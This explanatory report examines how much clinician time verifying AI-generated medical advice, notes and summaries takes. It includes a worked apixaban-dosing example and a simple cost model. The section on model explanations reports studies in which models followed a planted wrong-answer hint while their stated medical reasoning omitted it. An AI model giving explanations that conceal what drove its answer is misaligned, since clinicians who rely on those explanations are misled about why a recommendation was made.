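# The Cost of Verifying AI-Generated Medical Advice: How the Work Grows and What Can Reduce It

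## What AI writes for clinicians, and who is expected to check it

Clinicians use software built on large language models to answer medical questions, draft replies to patients, write visit notes, summarize records and propose diagnoses. A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Some of the text it generates is wrong in ways that could harm a patient, and the usual safeguard is for a clinician to read and correct it before use. Verification is the part of this work that involves comparing a statement with its source, the patient's record or medical knowledge to decide whether it is right. The verification burden is the time and attention this takes from clinicians.

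### The kinds of output

A physician who wants to know which anticoagulant suits a patient with failing kidneys can ask OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. It returns a few paragraphs that cite journal articles so that someone can check the sources. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* describes an agreement that lets OpenEvidence draw on the full text of *JAMA* and its sister journals for its answers.

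AI also drafts replies to patients. A patient writes through the clinic's online portal, the software drafts an answer, and the clinician edits and sends it. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), replies that physicians wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the model's drafts averaged 169, and the drafts that physicians had edited averaged 160. Physicians who assessed the unedited drafts saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one, mostly because the draft misjudged or misstated how urgent the situation was. The model is now several generations old, so the harm figures are out of date, but the difference in length still matters to anyone who has to read the drafts.

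Ambient scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a draft visit note. Within the first week of testing a note-writing tool on patients with prostate cancer, a physician named Parikh noticed that it repeatedly recorded slightly raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA) results as disease progression. PSA is a blood marker for the disease, and results vary somewhat from one test to the next. MDedge reported that Parikh caught the error because he reads all his notes after a visit, whether or not software wrote them.

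Other software summarizes existing records. The "hospital course" in a discharge summary describes what happened to a patient during the stay, and *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared those written by physicians with those written by a model inside the record system. The model's were 25% longer, yet residents made over 20% fewer edits to bring them up to standard. After these edits, senior physicians found the model's versions more complete. They also found slightly more confabulation in them, most of it minor, and attributed much of it to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

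The last kind is the proposed diagnosis or plan. A hospital physician types in a summary of the symptoms and findings and asks for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for physicians who do this, points out that the mental work shifts rather than disappears, because the physician still has to gather and condense the facts for the model and then judge its answer. Research systems go further and conduct the diagnostic conversation themselves. One, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), has performed strongly in simulated consultations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians.

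### How many clinicians use these tools

The best current figures for the United States come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one of 17 listed AI applications in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure is 81%, but that adds in the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the safer number. The physicians reported these uses, among others:

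| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

A vendor's poll of 519 clinicians, epocrates' *Survey* (2026), found much the same overall level, about seven in ten. Of the clinicians who use AI, 89% named lack of trust as a problem. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its product every day, a figure the American Medical Association repeats. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 39% use any tool for research summaries.

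Institutions have adopted these tools faster than individual physicians. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that in June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 68% of health systems had adopted note-taking tools and 36% had adopted tools that draft replies. Such figures count a hospital as an adopter even if only a few of its departments have turned the tool on, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and physicians' own answers.

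Use looks lower in Britain. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used an ambient scribe in August 2025 and another 39% meant to start soon. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* reports that 23% of respondents to a British Society for Rheumatology survey used AI in clinical practice every day and 39% never did, though only 155 people answered that question.

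### How a language model produces medical text

A language model generates text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. During training, the developer adjusts the model until its probabilities fit an enormous collection of existing text, and the model picks up a good deal of correct medicine this way. But no step in the procedure looks up whether a dose is right. A sentence with the wrong dose has the same grammar and assured tone as one with the right dose, so readers can't use fluency to judge accuracy.

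Many medical AI products search a collection of documents, such as journal articles or guidelines, before the model answers a question. The software adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Can AI Help Review the Medical Literature* (2025) contrasts general chatbots, whose data include the internet's misinformation, with tools such as Consensus and OpenEvidence that draw on more reliable sources. It says better sources solve only part of the problem, because the tools may miss important papers behind paywalls and do not appraise the studies they find.

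AI tools that retrieve documents tend to make different citation errors from models that work from memory. *Applications of Large Language Models in Pathology* describes a test of the references in 30 medical papers generated by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model working from memory. Of these references, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% had no errors. A tool that links to documents it has retrieved has much less opportunity to invent a reference, but it can still retrieve the wrong study, misread the right one, or cite a real article for a claim the article doesn't support.

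The source for visit notes and summaries is the transcript or the patient's record instead of journal articles. Speech recognition has to turn the conversation into text before the language model writes anything, and errors can enter at that stage. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists racial and dialect disparities in speech recognition accuracy among the open questions about scribes. Of the 141 British general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* who used a scribe, 32% encountered errors often or always. These were most common in consultations with several people in the room, in complicated histories, and in conversations not held in English.

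### Claims and the ways they fail

The natural unit of checking is the claim, a statement that can be true or false by itself. An invented line from a clinic note might read, "PSA rose to 4.8 on March 3, indicating progression; continue enzalutamide 160 mg daily." This line contains at least four claims: the value, the date, the interpretation, and the drug with its dose. A reader can confirm three of them and still miss an error in the fourth.

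A hallucination is a statement in AI output that its source or the patient's record does not support. The word suggests something bizarre, such as a medicine nobody prescribed, and that does happen. Parikh's case is more typical of what makes checking laborious. The laboratory value was real, and only the conclusion drawn from it had no basis. ("Confabulation", in the hospital-course comparison, is another name for the same fault.)

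An omission is something clinically important that the output should contain but does not. If the patient in the invented note had mentioned a seizure and the note left it out, every remaining claim could be correct and the note would still be dangerous, because enzalutamide can provoke seizures. Reading the note carefully would not reveal the gap, so the reader has to remember the conversation or go back to the recording. Omissions are also common. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which the models' versions matched the physicians' in overall quality but contained more errors, largely because they left things out.

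A cited claim has source support if the cited source reports the same thing. This is separate from whether the claim is true. A correct statement about a drug can cite a trial that never tested it, and an accurate report of a trial can mislead if the trial was poor or enrolled patients unlike the one being treated.

Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health-care quality, notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse.

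### The rule that a clinician reviews everything

The standard answer to all these faults is a human in the loop, a clinician who reads each output, corrects it and signs it off, taking responsibility for it. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, assumes that clinicians must review and revise drafts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls human review "not optional" even for low-risk work such as simplifying patient instructions or preparing letters to insurers. For diagnosis, *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* leaves the physician ultimately responsible for the decision.

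The rule is attractive partly because it resembles something medicine already does. Mindy Lee, a pediatric endocrinologist at Stanford, told epocrates that she reviews everything her ambient scribe generates, and likened this to signing off on notes by residents and fellows. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a resident has usually seen the patient, and the senior physician can ask what the resident saw and why they wrote the note as they did.

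In *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic object to the rule because it assumes that a clinician will review every output thoroughly. Proofreading text that one did not write is hard to do well, and a safeguard that depends on clinicians doing it all day without lapses, on top of patient care, is weaker than it sounds. They also consider the rule unfair, because if the review fails, the clinician who signed is blamed for an error that the software introduced. A post by the oncology educator Wade Swenson, reprinted in OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, summarizes the article's remedies as collaborative assurance, attention to usability, and models of shared responsibility. Clinicians would still review the output under these remedies, but their review would no longer be the only protection against errors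 reaching patients.

The article is a perspective piece and presents no measurements of its own, but research on how people work with automated systems supports its argument well. AHRQ, which describes the clinician as the "final filter", warns that people do not always review consistently. One reason is complacency. When a system is usually right, the person monitoring it grows less watchful and misses the few errors that occur. Another is that people remember better what they have composed themselves, so a physician who only reads a scribe's note may recall less of the visit, which makes omissions harder to notice. Clinicians also have a reason to read faster, because hospitals buy these tools to reduce their workload and careful review adds to it.

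*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* predicts that physicians who must check large numbers of generated notes will tire and review them incompletely. It cites earlier findings that physicians do not reliably catch transcription errors, and it favors having the physician write and the model review. Research summaries can also be hard to check. A clinician can check an answer about one guideline against that guideline, but epocrates observes that a summary of a whole field from unspecified sources is much harder to substantiate, especially for a reader who does not know the field.

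Few studies have asked clinicians how much AI-generated text they check. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at one Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, nearly always ChatGPT. These regular users said they verified an average of 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Of the 56, 36 had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected. The sample is small, and the tools were mostly consumer chatbots. People also tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true proportion checked may well be lower. Users who trusted the software more checked a smaller share of its output, as automation bias would predict, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

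## The steps of checking one answer

Suppose a physician asks an AI tool how to prevent stroke in an 81-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. The tool recommends the anticoagulant apixaban at the full dose of 5 mg twice daily and cites the US drug label. It also correctly states that the label lowers the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.) The tool uses a creatinine of 1.4, so it counts only one criterion and keeps the full dose. But the newest result in the man's record is 1.6, so he meets two criteria and should take half the dose the tool recommended.

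The rule is real and comes from the April 2025 apixaban label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Every citation in the answer is right but the advice is wrong, so whether a clinician catches the error depends on which checks they make. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the work into verifying the sources, their interpretation, and the summary, meaning the conclusion for the patient at hand. Six steps are more useful here because each needs different documents and knowledge.

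### 1. Does the source exist?

The clinician follows the link, or searches for the title in an index such as PubMed, and confirms that the authors, journal and year match. This takes almost no medical knowledge, so an assistant could do it. The check should catch an invented reference, but it can miss an outdated version of a real document. For example, the April 2025 revision of the apixaban label changed the section on interacting drugs, so a link to an earlier copy would pass this step and could still mislead.

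This step is still necessary with newer models. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* gave 203 orthopedic exam questions to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, and examined the references behind 88 of its answers. In 29 of them (33%), a reference was fabricated or misrepresented its source. This happened in half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Because the 88 included all 44 of the model's wrong answers, the 33% somewhat overstates the rate for the whole exam, which is about 23% after weighting. A bad reference is a useful warning sign, but the other half of the wrong answers had sound references, as the apixaban advice did.

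### 2. Does the source support the claim?

Next, the clinician has to find the supporting passage. They need to read medical prose comfortably and know how the document is laid out. For example, a drug label gives the dose rule in the dosage section and the warnings later. The search ends when they find the passage, but they can be sure it's missing only after reading the whole document, so unsupported claims take the longest to check.

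*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinical trial reports supported AI answers about the trials. GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, read the reports of 97 randomized trials and assessed each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct had distorted the result. The models answered a standard set of questions and explained each answer. For every answer, software retrieved the five passages of the trial report that best matched its wording, and GPT-5 then judged whether those passages supported it. The passages supported 60% to 65% of answers, depending on the model.

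The same answers mostly agreed with those of human reviewers. The paper's headline figure is 90% to 98% agreement when the finer grades are merged into two categories, but its detailed results show only about 80% in two of the five areas of bias. With the same two categories, GPT-5 and o3-mini matched the humans on the overall verdict for every trial, but about 37% of those verdicts had no support in the retrieved passages.

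The models probably did not invent the full third of their statements that lacked support. Support rose when the software retrieved more passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. One of the three models under test did all the judging, and all the trials came from one review of mental health programs. Still, the study gives good reason to think that a clinician who spot-checks an AI tool's conclusions and finds them right has learned little about whether the stated grounds are in the source.

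### 3. Was the source read correctly?

A passage can support a claim word for word and still not apply to the patient. To find out, the clinician reads the parts of the source that an AI answer tends to compress: who could enter the trial, whom it excluded, how large the effect was, and how strongly a guideline's panel backed its recommendation. This takes training in appraising research and usually some knowledge of the field.

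The apixaban label has two traps of this kind. The two-of-three rule applies only to atrial fibrillation. For a clot in a leg vein, the dose is 10 mg twice daily for a week and then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age, weight or creatinine. The label also advises against apixaban for patients with prosthetic heart valves, because nobody has studied its safety and efficacy in them. That warning is several pages after the dose rule, so a clinician who opened only the cited section would miss it. The man in the example has no prosthetic valve, and the tool applied the label correctly.

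Models often misstate the strength of evidence. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated it. Asked whether surgically fixing the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, the model acknowledged that there were only observational data and no randomized trials, but still answered "yes" instead of the correct "no evidence". It also sometimes confused treatments that trials had shown not to work with treatments whose trials were inconclusive. A clinician who only looked up the citations would miss these errors, because the studies are real and on the right subject.

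The evidence is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which used papers on microbes and cancer, most model ratings of evidence strength were within one level of the experts' consensus on a five-point scale. GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts. The comparison rested on 24 ratings, and one level can separate moderate evidence from strong. Still, a clinician can't correct a model's ratings by assuming that it always exaggerates.

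### 4. Are the facts about this patient right and current?

After checking the literature, the clinician opens the laboratory results, medication list, allergies, weight and recent notes in the patient's record. They need to know where to find each item and which value to use when there are several.

This step catches the apixaban error only if the clinician looks up the newest creatinine first and then compares it with the number in the answer. The creatinine of 1.4 is a real result from an earlier date, so someone who searches the record for 1.4 will find it and move on.

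| Criterion for the lower dose | Value the tool used | Newest value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 81 (met) | 81 (met) |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 72 kg (not met) | 72 kg (not met) |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.4 (not met) | 1.6 (met) |
| Dose under the rule | 5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg twice daily |

Other errors have no basis in the record. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, had physicians mark up what models wrote about published hospital cases. In one case, the model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's emergency department findings. An irregular pulse is the classic sign of atrial fibrillation, so the error could lead a reader toward the wrong diagnosis. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

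The most detailed count of errors in AI-written visit notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of consultations, mostly mock primary care visits, varying the model's instructions or the sequence of processing steps. Two doctors compared every sentence of the resulting 450 notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. That is roughly one major hallucination per five notes, or one per 155 sentences.

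Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabricated information and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that other staff act on.

The model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, now more than three years old, and current models may well do better. Results also varied widely around the average. One set of instructions produced a single major hallucination in 25 notes, while a procedure that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 25 of them. A hospital therefore can't infer its own scribe's error rate from the 1.47% average. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the starting instructions came from the company's product.

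### 5. Does the conclusion follow, and does it fit this patient?

The clinician now applies the rule to the patient's facts again, which may not require opening anything new. The tool's logic was sound, because with a creatinine of 1.4 the man meets only one criterion and should get the full dose. A clinician who checked only the reasoning would approve that answer, but with a creatinine of 1.6 the same reasoning gives 2.5 mg. The clinician therefore has to repeat this step after any correction to the patient's facts, even if the conclusion looked fine the first time.

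Deciding whether a valid conclusion suits the patient is a separate step that takes clinical judgment. The rise from 1.4 to 1.6 is small, but it crosses the threshold for halving the dose. It could be ordinary variation between tests, or the man's kidneys could be getting worse. The physician has to decide whether to repeat the test, how soon to check again, and whether anything in the man's history, such as a previous bleed, changes the balance between the risks of stroke and bleeding. The two-of-three rule doesn't cover these decisions. A valid conclusion can also be wrong for the patient because a guideline addresses one disease at a time and the patient has four.

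### 6. What is missing?

To find omissions, the clinician has to make their own list of what a complete answer would contain and check the AI's answer against it. This step requires more knowledge than any other, and the clinician may have to read the patient's whole record.

Much of the list for apixaban is in its label. Aspirin, anti-inflammatory painkillers and some common antidepressants raise the risk of bleeding, and the tool's answer mentions none of them. Suppose the man also takes itraconazole, an antifungal that raises the level of apixaban in the blood. The FDA label recommends halving the dose for a patient on 5 mg and avoiding the combination for a patient already on 2.5 mg. A clinician who noticed the antifungal but not the new creatinine would halve the dose and think the problem was solved, even though the label recommends that this patient avoid the combination.

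Asgari and colleagues also counted omissions. Reviewers marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as clinically relevant and missing from the note. This percentage is not comparable with the 1.47% for hallucinations, because one is a share of what people said and the other a share of what the model wrote. On average, there were almost four omissions per note and fewer than one hallucination for every two notes. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. The reviewers found the omissions by going through each transcript sentence by sentence, which a clinician with patients waiting will rarely do.

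Sometimes the missing information is the reason for a treatment. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) report the case of a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the hospital had started, but it left out why the patient was on an unusual combination of painkillers and a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, whether there had been a seizure, and whether anyone planned to lower the dose. The clinician already had the list of drugs from the medication record, but needed the reasons for them to decide whether to continue them.

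The paper calls this work reconstructive verification, in which the reviewer goes back to the source records to recover the reasoning, sequence or context that the text left out. Its example is discharge from a neonatal unit. In one account, a physician proposed removing a baby's feeding tube and the nurses successfully argued for keeping it in one more day. If the notes did not record what the nurses had seen at the bedside, a summary generated from those notes would not include it either, and a reviewer would have to find the nurses or the parents to learn why the tube stayed in. The paper uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for the position of a reviewer who has the duty to check but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it.

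The evidence for this is thin. The study drew on 64 public Reddit discussions, with no direct observation of a neonatal discharge that involved AI, and its account of missing reasons rests mainly on one thread. Another clinician in the discussions read every AI summary, added what was missing, and estimated that the tool still at least halved the time spent. Several clinicians valued links from each statement to the note behind it. Still, if a summary lists "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" for the man in the example without giving a reason, the next physician cannot tell whether the prescriber chose that dose deliberately or overlooked a test result.

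### Why the model's explanation can't fill the gap

A clinician who finds no reason in the text can ask the model for one, and many tools provide one without being asked. The explanation is useful because the clinician can check its argument. In the apixaban case, it identifies creatinine as the value the dose depends on, so the clinician knows what to look up. However, the explanation is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

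A model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so it can produce a persuasive medical argument even if that argument doesn't match the computation behind the recommendation. An explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it. Many models write their reasoning first, a technique known as chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may leave out whatever influenced the answer most.

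*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 medical exam questions with three models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. In one experiment, a hint named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's did so in about half the cases. The explanations that left out the hint gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined. Similarly, a physician who includes their own suspicion in a question could get an explanation that supports it and mistake that for independent confirmation. However, it made little difference when the example questions always had the correct answer in the same position.

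In another experiment, the researchers blanked out the parts of the question that the stated reasoning relied on, one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six mostly smaller models on 150 questions, in which removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

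These removal tests are weaker evidence than the hint tests. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is removed. That would also explain why the share was lowest on easy questions. Bolla and colleagues note that their test measures how outputs change, not how the model works internally. The hint result has also been challenged. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

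A clinician does not need to wait for that dispute to end. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, so an explanation's quality has to be judged separately from its faithfulness. If the apixaban tool had added a statement that it used the patient's latest laboratory results, the clinician would have had one more claim to check, and that claim would have been false. The software's log of which results it retrieved, with their dates, would have been much better evidence.

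## How the cost of checking grows, and when it exceeds the time saved

An AI-generated draft saves a clinician writing time, but checking it uses up some of the time saved. The simple model below illustrates when checking uses up all of it. The model's values are invented, and no study has fitted it to clinical work.

### A model of one answer

Suppose a physician could research and write the answer to a clinical question in 10 minutes. An AI tool instead produces a draft with 12 claims, and the physician decides how many to check.

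| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Time to write the answer unaided | 10 minutes |
| R | Time to read the draft | 1 minute |
| n | Number of claims in the draft | 12 |
| f | Share of the claims the physician checks | 0 to 1 |
| c | Time per check | 1.5 minutes |
| e | Share of claims that are wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that checking a wrong claim catches the error | 0.8 |
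| k | Time to fix one error | 2 minutes |

The physician reads the draft, checks fn claims, and fixes the errors those checks catch. On average, the time with AI is

R + fnc + fnedk

and the draft saves time if this is less than W. The last term, for corrections, is small here. Even if the physician checks every claim, it adds only 12 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.38 minutes, or 23 seconds. Without it the time is 1 + 18f minutes, so the draft saves time only if the physician checks fewer than half of the claims.

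A draft answer contains ne errors on average, and checking removes a share fd of them, leaving an average of ne(1 − fd) errors per answer.

| Share of claims checked | Time with AI, without corrections | Time saved | Residual errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 0.240 |
| A quarter | 5.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 0.192 |
| Half | 10 minutes | 0 | 0.144 |
| All | 19 minutes | −9 minutes | 0.048 |

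A physician who checks half the claims spends as long as writing the answer would have taken, and about one error remains in every seven answers. Checking every claim reduces this to about one error in every 21 answers but takes nearly twice as long as writing the answer.

Checking an AI-generated answer can take a physician longer than writing one. A physician who writes a dose while looking at the drug label has already checked it. When an AI tool writes the answer, the physician still has to open the label, and also has to look up claims they would never have included.

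The table leaves out the physician's own mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of how to measure the time AI saves, compares both the time and the errors with those of unaided work. Dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors let through gives a break-even time for correcting each error. Suppose the physician would have made 0.05 errors per answer unaided and now checks a quarter of the draft's claims. That saves 4.5 minutes and lets through 0.142 extra errors per answer, so the break-even time is about 32 minutes. If an error takes longer than that to correct later, using the tool loses time overall.

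Review time also limits how much any model can speed up the work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from many sectors, considers a workflow in which an expert reviews the AI's output and does the task themselves if the output is unsatisfactory. According to Lijo, the tasks took experts 404 minutes unaided, and grading an output, which stands in for reviewing it, took 109 minutes. Even if every draft from GPT-5 were right, experts who reviewed them all could work at most 3.6 times as fast. If GPT-5 had one attempt at each task and experts redid the failed ones from scratch, they would work only 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI announced that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the time the model took.

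### What makes the work grow

The work of checking claims against sources grows in proportion to the number of claims, which depends on the length of the draft. The time saved depends on what the clinician would have written. The AI-drafted patient messages described earlier were about five times as long as physicians' own replies. If claims rise in proportion to word count, a physician who checks such a draft must verify about five times as many claims as their own reply would have contained.

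The work of checking for consistency can grow faster, because any two claims in a draft may contradict each other. A note might give a creatinine of 1.6 in one paragraph and cite normal kidney function to justify the full dose of apixaban in another. A draft with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 for 12 claims and 276 for 24. Nobody compares every pair, since most are unrelated and a reader who remembers a short answer notices many contradictions without a separate search. But in a long summary, two contradictory claims may be pages apart, so the reader has to remember the first or go back for it.

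The time needed to find omissions depends on the length of the record, not the length of the draft. The formula leaves out this time, so it understates the work for anyone who looks for omissions. Asgari and colleagues examined visit notes whose transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences. Shortening the draft doesn't help much. A summary half as long has fewer claims to check, but the record is the same length and the summary is likely to omit more of it.

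The time per check varies too. Once the drug label is open, checking a second claim against the same page takes seconds. Checking takes longer when the text has gaps. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to construct a counterexample in the theory of AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. The counterexample was correct, but reviewing it took them longer than producing it with AI, mainly because the AI's write-ups were ambiguous and skipped steps. This is one case from mathematics, where reviewers have to follow every step, but a clinician who has to reconstruct why a summary recommends a drug is in a similar position.

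Finally, total work rises with the number of outputs, and AI makes outputs quick to produce. Suppose a physician used to research five questions a day at 10 minutes each, or 50 minutes in total. With the tool, the same physician asks 20 questions a day and checks a quarter of the claims, which takes 5.5 minutes per answer, or 110 minutes in total. Each answer takes about half as long as before, but the day's total has more than doubled. The additional answers may well be worth the extra time.

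Some outputs have no use. An opinion piece in HealthManagement (2026) cites a pilot in which software drafted replies to about 80% of the messages that clinicians never answered. The piece divides the verification burden into detecting, evaluating and correcting errors, and notes that no one has yet published a direct measurement of this burden as a separate cost in clinical settings.

Examples from other fields show that reviewers can receive more material than they can fully check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, even though each had gone through three to five expert reviews. The reviewers could have looked up any one of those references, but not every reference in every paper. The paper also describes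 the security reports sent to cURL, an open-source tool for transferring data. In 2025, AI wrote about 20% of them, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, so maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find a valid one.

### Why better models do not remove the problem

In the visit notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about one sentence in 68 contained a hallucination. A reviewer therefore has to read 68 sentences, on average, to come across one. If the model hallucinated a tenth as often, the reviewer would have to read 680. An accuracy figure describes the whole set of sentences, so the reviewer can't use it to identify which ones are wrong.

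In the model above, catching one error takes c/(ed) minutes of checking, which is 94 minutes when 2% of claims are wrong and almost 16 hours when 0.2% are. The physician saves time only by checking fewer than about half of the claims, whether errors are common or rare.

Accuracy does matter for patients. At an error rate of 0.2%, a draft that nobody checks contains 0.024 errors on average, half as many as remain after full checking in the draft with a 2% error rate. A physician who knew the rate was 0.2% could reasonably check much less. But they would need to know the rate for that tool and that kind of question, and measuring it requires checking a great many answers.

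Lijo examines a worker who knows the error rate and chooses the checking time that minimizes the expected total time. The chance of finding an error rises quickly in the first minutes of checking and then levels off. The worker stops when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error adds 600 minutes later. The worker then stops once the chance that an error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

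That stopping point does not depend on how good the model is. If 10% of drafts are wrong, it is best to check for about 12 minutes, and if 1% are wrong, for less than one minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model therefore makes the work "faster, not cleaner", as Lijo puts it, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find lowers the stopping point, so fewer errors escape. The constant 0.85% depends on the assumed detection curve. With other curves, the share of drafts sent out with an error drifts as the model improves.

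The same calculation gives a reason to err on the side of distrust. A worker who believes the model is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task in this example, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the cost of the additional errors is included. A worker who underrates the model by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. (These figures apply to models with error rates above 8.5%.)

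Lijo tested the effect of overtrust with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave this true rate, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with an error. Given those time values, skipping the full check would be sensible if the error rate were 3%, so the false rate caused the harm. The reviewer was software following time values set in its instructions, so the result shows little about how a tired physician would behave.

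The person who checks AI output is often not the person harmed by a missed error, which makes the problem worse. In a hospital, the physician spends time checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against their own loss from a mistake, while the institution has different gains and losses. As the AI improves, the worker expects to catch fewer errors per hour, so a rational worker may check less than the institution would want. In the model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can also lead one worker to verify the output and another to accept it unchecked.

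### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the time it takes. If H is the harm from one uncaught error, measured in the same units as the checking time, the condition is edH > c. With the values above, H must exceed 94 minutes. A wrong publication year in a citation does less harm than that, so the year isn't worth checking for its own sake. A wrong anticoagulant dose can cause a stroke or a major bleed, so the dose would be worth checking even if the model made a hundredth as many errors.

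The rule is sound but hard to apply, because clinicians rarely know either the harm or the error rate. The error rate changes with the product, its version, its instructions and the type of question. Confirming that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example would require checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. Harm is even harder to estimate, because the same wrong dose may do nothing to one patient and kill another, and equating a stroke with a number of minutes of a physician's time is arbitrary.

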